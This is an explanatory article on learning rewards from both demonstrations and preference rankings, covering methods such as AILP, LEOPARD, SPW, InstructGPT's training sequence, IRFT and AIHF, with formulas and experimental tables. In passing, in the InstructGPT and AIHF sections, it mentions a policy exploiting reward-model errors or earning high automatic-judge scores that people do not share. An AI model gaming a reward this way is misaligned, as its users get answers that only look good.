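The repair is to remove the policy's influence before using the scores to predict an answer. Let $d$ be the discriminator's score, which estimates $\log q - \log \pi_k$, where $q$ is the probability that the expert takes an action and $\pi_k$ is the probability that the current policy does. AILP, the method of Taranovic and colleagues, predicts comparisons from

$$r(s,a) = d(s,a) + \log \pi_k(a \mid s) \approx \log q(a \mid s).$$

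In all three situations above, this gives −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so the preference loss no longer conflicts with the demonstration loss.

AILP also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a hinge loss, which is zero whenever the preferred trajectory already has the higher total. The Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.31 when the preferred trajectory leads by 1, so training keeps widening the gap. Taranovic and colleagues found that this widening made training unstable, particularly when the two trajectories were about equally good. Leaving out the $\log \pi_k$ term also led to poor results.

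The policy itself still trains on $d$ alone. The $\log \pi_k$ term tended to dominate the reward and made the agent's value estimates unreliable.

### What one demonstration added

Taranovic and colleagues tested AILP with a synthetic annotator on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a door or pressing a button. With one demonstration, AILP tended to learn much faster than PEBBLE, a method that learns from preferences alone. It also beat running PEBBLE after either behavioural cloning or D-REX. Without preferences, success rates stopped improving early and stayed low. On HalfCheetah, however, PEBBLE learned faster at first, and AILP only caught up by the end.

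The table shows success rates on one task, opening a window, for different amounts of each kind of feedback. The imperfect demonstration came from a half-trained policy that usually couldn't finish the task.

| Comparisons per 5,000 steps | No demonstration | One expert demonstration | One imperfect demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55% | 7% |
| 1 | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| 5 | 65% | 85% | 83% |
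| 10 | 72% | 98% | 97% |
| 20 | 98% | 97% | 100% |

An imperfect demonstration was nearly useless by itself, but with even a few comparisons it was about as good as an expert one. With either kind of demonstration, 10 comparisons per 5,000 steps worked as well as 20 did without one. At 20, adding a demonstration made no real difference. These figures are noisy, though. With 20 comparisons, three expert demonstrations led to a success rate of only 82%, lower than with one or none.

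### Ranking demonstrations above everything the agent does

LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, turns all feedback into rankings and has no discriminator. It ranks demonstrations above all of the agent's past and future behaviour, except for failed demonstrations, which show what not to do and rank below all of it. If someone has ranked the demonstrations against each other, LEOPARD uses that order too, and it treats each preference as a separate ranking of two clips. Ranking demonstrations against the agent's behaviour resembles the automatic labelling in the Atari experiments, except that LEOPARD keeps applying it to new behaviour throughout training.

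The result is a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked. To turn it into a likelihood, Brown and colleagues treat each trajectory $\tau_i$ as a choice from a set that contains it and everything ranked beneath it:

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k \prec \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}.$$

The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these factors. A trajectory with nothing beneath it has a factor of 1.

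Suppose the reward model gives one demonstration a score of 2 and two agent clips scores of 1 and 0, with β = 1. The demonstration's factor is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} = 0.67.$$

Both clips have a factor of 1, so the likelihood is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Training raises the demonstration's score and lowers both clips' scores, pushing the higher-scoring clip down 2.7 times as hard as the other. If a person then ranks the higher-scoring clip above the other, the likelihood is multiplied by 0.73 and falls to 0.49, which is the probability that the Plackett-Luce model gives to the complete ranking of the three.

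Adding a failed demonstration with a score of −1 would lower the successful demonstration's factor to 0.64. The two clips would then rank above the failed demonstration, with factors of 0.88 and 0.73.

LEOPARD gives each demonstration its own factor, whereas a simpler formula would calculate the probability of choosing any of the demonstrations over the agent's behaviour. Suppose two demonstrations score 5 and 0, and an agent clip scores 2. The simpler formula gives a probability of 0.95, so the loss is almost zero even though the clip outscores one of the demonstrations. In LEOPARD, the weaker demonstration has a factor of only 0.12, which keeps the loss high until training corrects the order. Brown and colleagues describe how the simpler formula's error could trap an agent that has to pass through behaviour like the weaker demonstration to reach the better one, because the agent would lose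 reward on the way and turn back.

They also prove that if the total ranking loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward model puts every ranked pair in the right order. If a trajectory scored no higher than one ranked beneath it, its factor would be at most one half, which alone would add at least log 2 to the loss. With thousands of comparisons, some of them wrong or contradictory, training is unlikely to get the total that low.

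### LEOPARD against AILP and a sequence

Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with AILP and with IRL followed by preference fine-tuning. They used 16 runs per condition on four simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, Ant, Lunar Lander and Cliff Walking (crossing a grid without stepping off a cliff). All the demonstrations and preferences were synthetic. The table shows the average true reward at the end of training, using the best setting of each baseline for each task.

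| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | IRL, then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

LEOPARD won on every task by a wide margin, but the baselines were weak. The version of AILP in this test lacked the original's exploratory pretraining and its method of choosing questions. Brown and colleagues consider this fair because LEOPARD could also use both additions. They also chose an amount of feedback that let LEOPARD do moderately well with only one kind of feedback, and this amount may have been too little for AILP.

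With twice as many demonstrations and no preferences, IRL, the first stage of the sequence, did better than the full sequence on all four tasks. It scored 1,790 on HalfCheetah, 849 on Cliff Walking, −159 on Lunar Lander and 1,780 on Ant. The sequence may have done worse because it had fewer demonstrations or because the fine-tuning hurt it. AILP also did better with demonstrations alone on three of the four tasks. The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs with extremely low rewards, which removed seven of the 16 runs for the sequence and two for LEOPARD.

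### Whether a mixture beats a single kind of feedback

In the same study, Brown and colleagues trained LEOPARD on five combinations of feedback. Mixtures used less of each kind, for instance half the demonstrations and half the preferences. The ranges are standard errors.

| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
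| Demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Preferences and demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Successful and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

No mixture was best in every environment. Demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, while preferences with demonstrations did best on HalfCheetah. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the difference between these two approaches is smaller than the uncertainty. According to the paper's text, the mixture of all three types of feedback did best on Cliff Walking, but in its table of final scores, successful and failed demonstrations together scored highest.

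Failed demonstrations made results much worse on the two walking robots. These demonstrations came from agents trained to earn as little reward as possible, so a learning agent may seldom have behaved like those agents.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested a joint method on four kinds of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, numerical ratings and stops, which record when a supervisor interrupts the agent. The reward network predicts the reward for each step and how uncertain that prediction is. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for the probability of the observed feedback, and training maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward.

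| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Comparisons and demonstrations | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 77 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 76 | 94 |

Here, adding one kind of feedback doesn't reduce the others, so a mixture contains more feedback. Even so, combining comparisons and demonstrations beat using the better of the two alone only in CartPole. In Lunar Lander, adding 256 comparisons to 32 demonstrations lowered the score from 116 to 76. Brown and colleagues, using a different method, had also found that demonstrations alone worked best in that game.

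Combining all four kinds of feedback was the most reliable, but ratings and stops contributed much of the improvement. Demonstrations with stops, for example, scored about 85 or more on every task. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of feedback items constant, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind on the continuous-control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better.

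How a program combines feedback also matters. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes training a separate reward model for each of six kinds of feedback and averaging their predictions. On HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind, but on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it did no better than a typical single kind. Baur and colleagues also tried averaging, which scored 60 in Lunar Lander, compared with 94 for joint training on the same kinds of feedback. Separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales, which distorts the average.

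A person's choice of feedback type could provide information that these methods don't use. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, someone watching a robot near lava can either correct its path or switch it off. A program that modelled this choice could rule out more rewards than one that ignored it, provided the person chose with some care.

### Using a demonstration to assign credit

SPW, the method from *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, has no separate demonstration loss. It uses demonstrations to estimate which steps of a clip explain a person's preference. For step $t$, the program finds the most similar state and action in the demonstrations and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. The weight of the step is

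$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\lambda}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\lambda}},$$

where the sum runs over all steps in the clip and the temperature λ sets how sharply the weights favour the closest steps. The program then uses the weighted total $\sum_t w_t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a clip has three steps at distances of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 from the demonstration. With a temperature λ of 0.7, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a person's answer changes the reward of the first step about seven times as much as that of the third. With a very large λ, all three weights are one third, and the method becomes ordinary preference learning. Of the five temperatures in the published test, 0.7 worked best.

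The main experiments used eight Meta-World tasks, with one demonstration and 200 synthetic comparisons for each. The agent learned from stored trajectories and never practised in the environment. The table shows average success rates over five runs. "Policy first" means behavioural cloning before preference learning. "Reward first" means pretraining the reward model on scores that measure similarity to the demonstration. "Automatic labels" means adding comparisons that rank the demonstration above stored trajectories.

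| Task | Preferences alone | Policy first | Reward first | Automatic labels | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugging a peg | 28% | 25% | 23% | 24% | 63% |
| Closing a box | 2% | 2% | 0% | 12% | 41% |
| Sweeping | 23% | 19% | 0% | 39% | 75% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 25% | 29% | 28% | 43% | 64% |
| Pulling a handle | 27% | 28% | 20% | 46% | 59% |
| Turning a dial | 44% | 40% | 38% | 42% | 48% |
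| Opening a drawer | 95% | 94% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| Pulling a lever | 95% | 96% | 56% | 59% | 98% |

Averaged over the eight tasks, SPW succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 42% for preferences alone. Pretraining the policy made hardly any difference, and pretraining the reward model lowered the average to 31%. This is direct evidence against training on demonstrations first and preferences second, but the conditions suited that order poorly. A network pretrained on a single demonstration can easily overfit. Cloning the policy first helped in Atari mainly by improving exploration, and the agent here doesn't explore.

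The method also worked with 200 comparisons from experienced human annotators. SPW succeeded 56% of the time at closing the box and 70% at sweeping into the hole, compared with 2% and 40% for the method with automatic labels.

SPW's weights are likely to be misleading when an attempt loses a comparison because of a mistake. If a robot approaches an object correctly and then knocks it over, only the approach resembles the demonstration, so SPW attributes the lost comparison mostly to the approach.

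### Forgetting and tuning

Joint training should keep the reward model from losing what it can learn only from the demonstrations. In the earlier rug example, a fine-tuned network could stop penalising the rug without increasing its fine-tuning loss. With LEOPARD, if the agent steps on the rug later, the reward model is still trained to score that trajectory below the demonstration. But the experiments compare only final performance, so they don't measure how much forgetting occurred when the two forms were used in sequence.

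AILP keeps only the 300 most recent comparisons. It has to update the discriminator every 20 steps because the policy keeps changing, and training on a growing set of comparisons that often would take a lot of computation. Taranovic and colleagues also reasoned that clips of much older policies would help little.

Joint training doesn't remove the need for tuning either. AILP has no handover to schedule, but it needs a value for α. With α at 0.1, the agent performed about as well as one trained without preferences, and at 100, about as well as one trained without demonstrations. Someone has to find a good value in between, which is hard without a true reward to check against.

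LEOPARD makes it easier to decide when to stop fitting the reward model. Its ranking loss can't fall below zero, so fitting can stop when the loss levels off. Brown and colleagues stopped after three consecutive steps that each changed the loss by less than 10%. They still had to decide how to weight the data sources, and they added a penalty for rewards that change abruptly from one step to the next.

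MAVRL has no hand-set weights between kinds of feedback. Each kind's influence depends on the number of items and their assumed reliability, β, so a wrong β has the same effect as a wrong weight. Baur and colleagues tested this on three grids and found the same pattern on each. On the grids with a cliff and with rare rewards, a model trained on all four kinds kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons were noisier than assumed, but only 38 to 50% when demonstrations were noisier than assumed. With the same error in demonstrations, a model trained on demonstrations alone kept 10 to 19%, so the other feedback partly made up for the error.

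### When the agent overtakes the demonstrator

LEOPARD's central assumption, that a demonstration ranks above any alternative, becomes false once the agent does better than the demonstration. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of ranking, but only in the limit of infinite β, where the demonstrator never errs.

Suppose the demonstration is worth 2 under the true reward, and the agent has produced clips worth 3 and 1. The demonstration's factor is then only 0.24, and the loss is 1.41. Raising the demonstration's score to 4 lowers the loss to 0.35, so training favours this wrong reward. LEOPARD asks people to compare the agent's clips only with each other, so their answers are consistent with either reward and can't show that the agent's best clip is better than the demonstration.

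The LEOPARD experiments hardly test this problem, because the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward. In Cliff Walking, however, Brown and colleagues had to stop ranking the agent's behaviour above failed demonstrations, because the agent can easily do just as badly.

Some evidence suggests that AILP can outperform its demonstrator. On a harder Meta-World task, pulling a lever, the expert policy succeeded only 22% of the time. Taranovic and colleagues report that their agent succeeded more often on average, although its success rate stayed below 50% and varied a lot between runs.

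A safer assumption is that a demonstration is better than random behaviour, which stays true however good the agent becomes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* makes this assumption, which worked better in its experiments than ranking demonstrations above other imperfect behaviour. This assumption gives less guidance later in training, because a competent attempt and an excellent one both look very different from random behaviour.

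An advantage of training on demonstrations first and rankings second is that the rankings can overwrite what the reward model wrongly learned from a mediocre demonstrator. In joint training, the demonstrations, including any errors, keep influencing the model for as long as their loss term remains. Reducing that term's weight over time is a possible compromise, but the right schedule depends on the task, as Ibarz and colleagues found when they phased out imitation in Atari games.

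## Demonstrations and rankings in language model training

Language models learn from demonstrations and rankings, as robots and game-playing agents do, but in much larger amounts. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the complete answer. Demonstrations are answers that people write, and rankings order several of the model's own answers by preference. Behavioural cloning is called supervised fine-tuning when applied to language models.

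### The InstructGPT sequence

GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to continue text from the internet, often ignored what users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors providing the feedback. The training had three stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors provided for each prompt |
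|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of the policy | 12,725 | One written answer |
| Fitting the reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores | 31,144 | No answers or rankings |

The first number overstates how much people wrote. Contractors often wrote an instruction together with several examples of it, and the researchers made multiple training items from each instruction by sampling different sets of examples. The written answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for prompts from customers.

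A ranking of 4 answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so the second stage produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. As with ranked robot trajectories, most of these pairs overlap. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the loss over them:

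$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $K$ is the number of answers, and $y_w$ is the higher-ranked answer in each pair. The loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to each pair instead of the Plackett-Luce model to the whole ranking. The two give similar results. For three answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the product of the three pairwise probabilities is 0.47, and Plackett-Luce gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.49.

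In the third stage, the policy answers customers' prompts and earns

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the policy from the first stage. (This β sets the strength of a penalty and isn't the rationality coefficient, although it will turn out to have a similar effect.) The second term lowers the reward when the policy writes answers that the fine-tuned model would have found unlikely. It limits how far the policy can go in exploiting errors in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02.

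In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. Even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better than GPT-3, with 175 billion. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved people's ratings of the answers, and reinforcement learning on the rankings improved them further.

The rankings were noisier than the labels for Atari clips. Two contractors comparing the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and people erred independently, each person would have to be wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 5 to 10% in Atari. But much of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, because two people can reasonably want different things from a story or summary. The reward model predicted choices with 72% accuracy for the contractors whose rankings it was trained on and 70% for other contractors.

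### What the demonstrations prepared

The demonstrations gave the policy its starting point. They also improved the sets of answers that contractors ranked, because most of those answers came from fine-tuned models. They continued to influence the policy through $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ during reinforcement learning, after the last ranking had been collected.

The demonstrations' effect on the reward model is harder to find. The paper's main text describes a reward model that started from the fine-tuned model's weights, with a new output layer that produces a single score. This would pass on whatever the fine-tuned model had learned from the demonstrations. But according to the appendix, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model trained on nine public language datasets, including reading comprehension and science questions. Ouyang and colleagues call this a historical accident and report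 similar results when the reward model started from plain GPT-3 or from the fine-tuned model.

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reward-model pretraining. The result suggests that the demonstrations gave the reward model no noticeable head start. However, the paper gives no figures for the comparison, and the reward model then learned from rankings for more than 33,000 prompts. With that much data, a head start could disappear even if it would have saved many questions in a smaller project. GPT-3 had also been trained on a large part of the internet, so it may already have learned most of what a network could learn about good writing from 13,000 short answers.

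The researchers used the demonstrations to set the reward model's zero point, which comparisons can't determine. They shifted all the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged 0.

The researchers also used the reward model to choose the final version of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The fine-tuned models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, predicting new demonstrations less well. But models that trained for longer got higher ratings from both the reward model and people, so the researchers continued for 16 passes.

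### Learning a reward from written answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes demonstrations more probable without learning a reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, argue that this wastes information, because a demonstration also shows what its author considers good. They apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models, looking for the reward $r$ whose best policy, under the same kind of penalty as in InstructGPT, makes the demonstrations most probable.

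That best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

It starts from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ then rescales the results to sum to 1. As in maximum-entropy IRL, increasing the probability of a demonstration means raising the score of the expert's answer and lowering the scores of the model's own answers. The basic step is therefore to mark the expert's answer as better than the model's, much as the automatic labels do in Atari.

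Li, Li and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. One, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), trains a separate reward model and then trains a policy on its scores. RFT is meant to alternate between these two steps, but in their experiments they trained the reward model once on the whole dataset before training the policy. This is reward-model pretraining on demonstrations in the strict sense, although they did not go on to train the reward model on rankings.

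The other algorithm, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

An answer's reward is thus how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. In a comparison between two answers, that term cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, uses the same identity to train a policy on preferences directly. IRFT applies it to a written answer $y$ and the model's own answer $\tilde y$ with the loss

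$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-(g(y) - g(\tilde y))}\Big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both values of $g$ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the expert's answer and halves the probability of the model's own answer, the difference in $g$ is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

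An earlier method, SPIN, takes the same step but comes from a different idea, a game that a model plays against its previous version (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*). The old model answers the prompts in the demonstration data, and the new model learns to tell those answers from the demonstrations. The new model then becomes the old one for the next round. Li, Li and colleagues show that SPIN is a special case of IRFT in which the model rarely regenerates its answers.

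One pair of answers from SPIN is about how commuters in Southampton travel. The model's answer contains made-up statistics, such as 55% of them driving. The dataset's answer has a disclaimer about lacking current figures, then names buses as historically the most popular choice. If many pairs look like this, the model learns to avoid making up numbers more directly than it could from the good answers alone.

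### Why it can beat imitation

If the reward can take any value, the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable reproduces them exactly as often as they occur in the data. Supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum, so learning a reward first seems unnecessary.

One reason inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can give a different result from supervised fine-tuning is that the reward is limited to a range in practice. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three possible answers and a reference model that considers them equally likely. The only demonstration is the third answer. Supervised fine-tuning eventually gives it a probability of 100%. If the reward has to lie between 0 and β, IRL gives it only 58% and leaves 21% for each of the others. This can preserve useful knowledge from the reference model, but the benefit comes entirely from the limit on the reward.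 If the reward can go up to 5β, the third answer gets almost 99%.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to continue text that an expert has begun. When the model writes by itself, it can drift away from the demonstrations, as a robot trained by behavioural cloning does. Methods that compare the expert's answer with the model's own lower the probability of mistakes the model actually makes. The two approaches may therefore produce different models after limited training, even if they share an optimum.

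Li, Li and colleagues trained models on the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of compared answers, without showing them the rejected ones. On new pairs, models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one on average, while models trained with RFT and IRFT learned to distinguish them. So a reward learned from demonstrations can carry over to preferences. But these demonstrations already relied on human judgment, because someone had chosen each answer over an alternative.

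Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. They reused 50,000 prompts from its fine-tuning data. More supervised fine-tuning on that data either didn't improve the model or made it worse. SPIN raised its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests including school mathematics and general knowledge, from 58.14 to 63.16. This was comparable to the score of a model trained on an additional 62,000 preferences.

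Later gains were smaller. Li, Li and colleagues scored the same Zephyr model at 59.48 and raised its average to 61.02 with two rounds of SPIN and 61.03 with the best version of IRFT, so updating the model's own answers more often made no visible difference to the best average. With a model of 1.4 billion weights, IRFT improved the average only from 37.27 to 37.69, while supervised fine-tuning left it unchanged. They do not report how much results varied between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

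### Once the model writes as well as the expert

These methods learn from the difference between the model's answers and the expert's, so the training signal disappears as the model improves. When both come from the same distribution, which answer is labeled "better" is effectively random. The upward and downward pushes cancel on average, and the lowest possible loss is 0.69, its starting value. Chen and colleagues prove that their objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the data.

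Fitting a model to demonstrations makes training stable, but it also limits the model to the demonstrator's level. Suppose that 80% of the written answers to a type of arithmetic problem are correct, and the model already gets 95% right. The best fit to the demonstrations is a model that gets 80% right, so if training continues towards that fit, the model will get worse at these problems. Rankings don't impose this limit. In Pong, for example, agents trained on comparisons outplayed the demonstrator.

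Scores that grew endlessly during IRL made it hard to decide when to stop and begin fine-tuning on preferences. Chen and colleagues avoid this growth by using a logistic loss, which barely decreases when an already large gap between scores widens.

### One objective for both forms

The next step is to let written answers and rankings train the same reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose a method they call AIHF, short for Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback. It chooses the reward model's weights θ to maximise

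$$w_1\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_\theta(x, y_w) - R_\theta(x, y_l))}}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the current reward:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is high when the policy derived from the reward assigns high probability to the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. The second is high when the reward predicts the preferences $\mathcal{P}$. KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of an initial model $\pi_0$, and $w_1$ sets the weight on the demonstrations. With $w_1 = 0$, the reward depends only on preferences, and the method becomes ordinary RLHF.

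Training repeats these steps:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on the current reward.
2. The program draws a demonstration from the data and an answer from the policy. It raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers that of the policy's answer.
3. It draws a ranked pair from the data. It raises the reward of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other.

A ranked pair changes the reward model less as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct order. A demonstration keeps changing the model regardless of that probability, until the policy's answers resemble the demonstrations closely enough for its two changes to the reward model to cancel.

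Li, Zeng and colleagues also analyse how the usual sequence combines the two forms of feedback. In RLHF, the final policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\, e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward from preferences. The fine-tuned model's probabilities can be written, up to rescaling, as $e^{R_D/\beta}$ for some reward $R_D$ from demonstrations. The final policy therefore behaves as if it had been trained on $R_D + R$. Each reward gets full weight, even if it is based on very little data.

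Their example has one prompt with two equally good answers, A and B, and β = 1. The table gives the probability that each method's final policy generates A. The first two rows are theirs, and the third applies the same formulas to a case where both kinds of feedback favor the same answer.

| Demonstrations of A and B | Comparisons won by A and B | RLHF | AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 6 and 4 | 60% | 51% |
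| 6 and 4 | 50 and 50 | 60% | 51% |
| 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | 69% | 60% |

In the first row, a slight imbalance in ten comparisons determines RLHF's result, while AIHF weights all 110 pieces of evidence equally and stays close to 50%. In the third row, each source gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. RLHF multiplies them and gets 2.25 to 1, which is higher than either source supports.

But the example assumes that a good policy should write each answer as often as people choose it, whereas developers usually want the best answer every time. With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the penalty is weaker and differences in reward count 50 times as much as with β = 1, so the RLHF policy in the first row would almost always write A. That does no harm if the answers are equally good, and it's what a developer wants if A is better. Still, the analysis shows that noisy comparisons can override a large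 number of demonstrations, and a small β makes this worse.

### What joint training gained

Li, Zeng and colleagues gave every method 10,000 demonstrations in the experiments on Anthropic-HH and varied the number of preferences. The policy had 1 billion weights. A separate reward model, which other researchers had trained to measure helpfulness and harmlessness, scored the results.

| Preferences | DPO | RLHF | AIHF |
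|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 1.17 ± 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 1.19 ± 0.07 |

AIHF did better with 5,000 preferences than RLHF did with 10,000, and the gap is much larger than the reported variation. Using the demonstrations to train the reward as well as the policy therefore helped more than doubling the number of preferences. Among these language model experiments, this is the most direct measurement of how much labeling can be saved.

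The result doesn't measure human time, though. Language models wrote the "demonstrations", which were the preferred answers from the same collection of comparisons. Writing 10,000 answers from scratch would take people far longer than making 5,000 extra comparisons. The result also depends on an automatic judge, and a policy can earn a high score from such a judge without people liking its answers more.

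A larger test used models with 7 billion weights, about 208,000 demonstrations from the UltraChat dataset, and 61,000 preferences from the UltraFeedback dataset. The scores are averages on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, after supervised fine-tuning | 59.46 |
| SPIN, demonstrations only | 60.35 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 61.68 |
| DPO | 63.19 |
| Direct AIHF | 64.29 |
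| AIHF | 64.75 |

Li, Zeng and colleagues treat Zephyr-7B-beta as the RLHF baseline, which makes the gain 3.1 points. But Zephyr's developers used DPO, as Li, Li and colleagues note. The gain is 1.6 points over the DPO model that Li, Zeng and colleagues report separately. The two DPO models differ by 1.5 points, so details of training can matter about as much as the choice between joint and sequential learning. The leaderboard also tests knowledge and reasoning more than whether people like the answers.

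Direct AIHF is a simpler version that adds the supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss, without a separate reward model. The researchers tried three weights for the demonstrations: 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The smallest worked best, with an average score of 64.28, compared with 63.46 for the largest. With a weight of zero, the method reduces to DPO, which scored 63.19. A small weight on the demonstrations thus seems to help, while a larger one adds little, perhaps because the starting model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

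The researchers also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. This test is especially useful because it separates what the reward model has learned from what the policy has learned.

| Reward model trained on | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
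| Demonstrations and preferences (AIHF) | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Almost all of the improvement was in reasoning. Accuracy on both kinds of chat fell slightly, and safety hardly changed. This is possibly because a demonstration of good reasoning shows how to reach a correct answer, while a comparison shows only that one attempt was better. For judgments of tone or helpfulness, comparisons may already provide most of the useful information. In InstructGPT, by contrast, starting the reward model from a network trained to imitate demonstrations made no noticeable difference. AIHF uses demonstrations to train the score itself, against answers that the policy writes, so the reward model can learn more from them.

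Joint training also takes more computation, since the policy has to write new answers while the reward model learns. RFT needs about as much computing time as standard RLHF. IRFT needs only as much memory as supervised fine-tuning, but it must generate an answer to every training prompt. The researchers' hardware couldn't run the reinforcement learning algorithm they had planned for AIHF at 7 billion weights, so they had the policy write several answers to each prompt, scored these with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst.

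### Answers and rankings from other models

InstructGPT used demonstrations and rankings from people, but the later experiments mostly didn't. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations in UltraChat, which is why the answer about Southampton includes an apology for having no access to current data. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback. The comparison between joint and sequential training at 7 billion weights therefore tests two ways to use AI-generated data. It shows which method gets more out of a given dataset, but how many human hours either would save depends on how people's answers and rankings differ from a model's.

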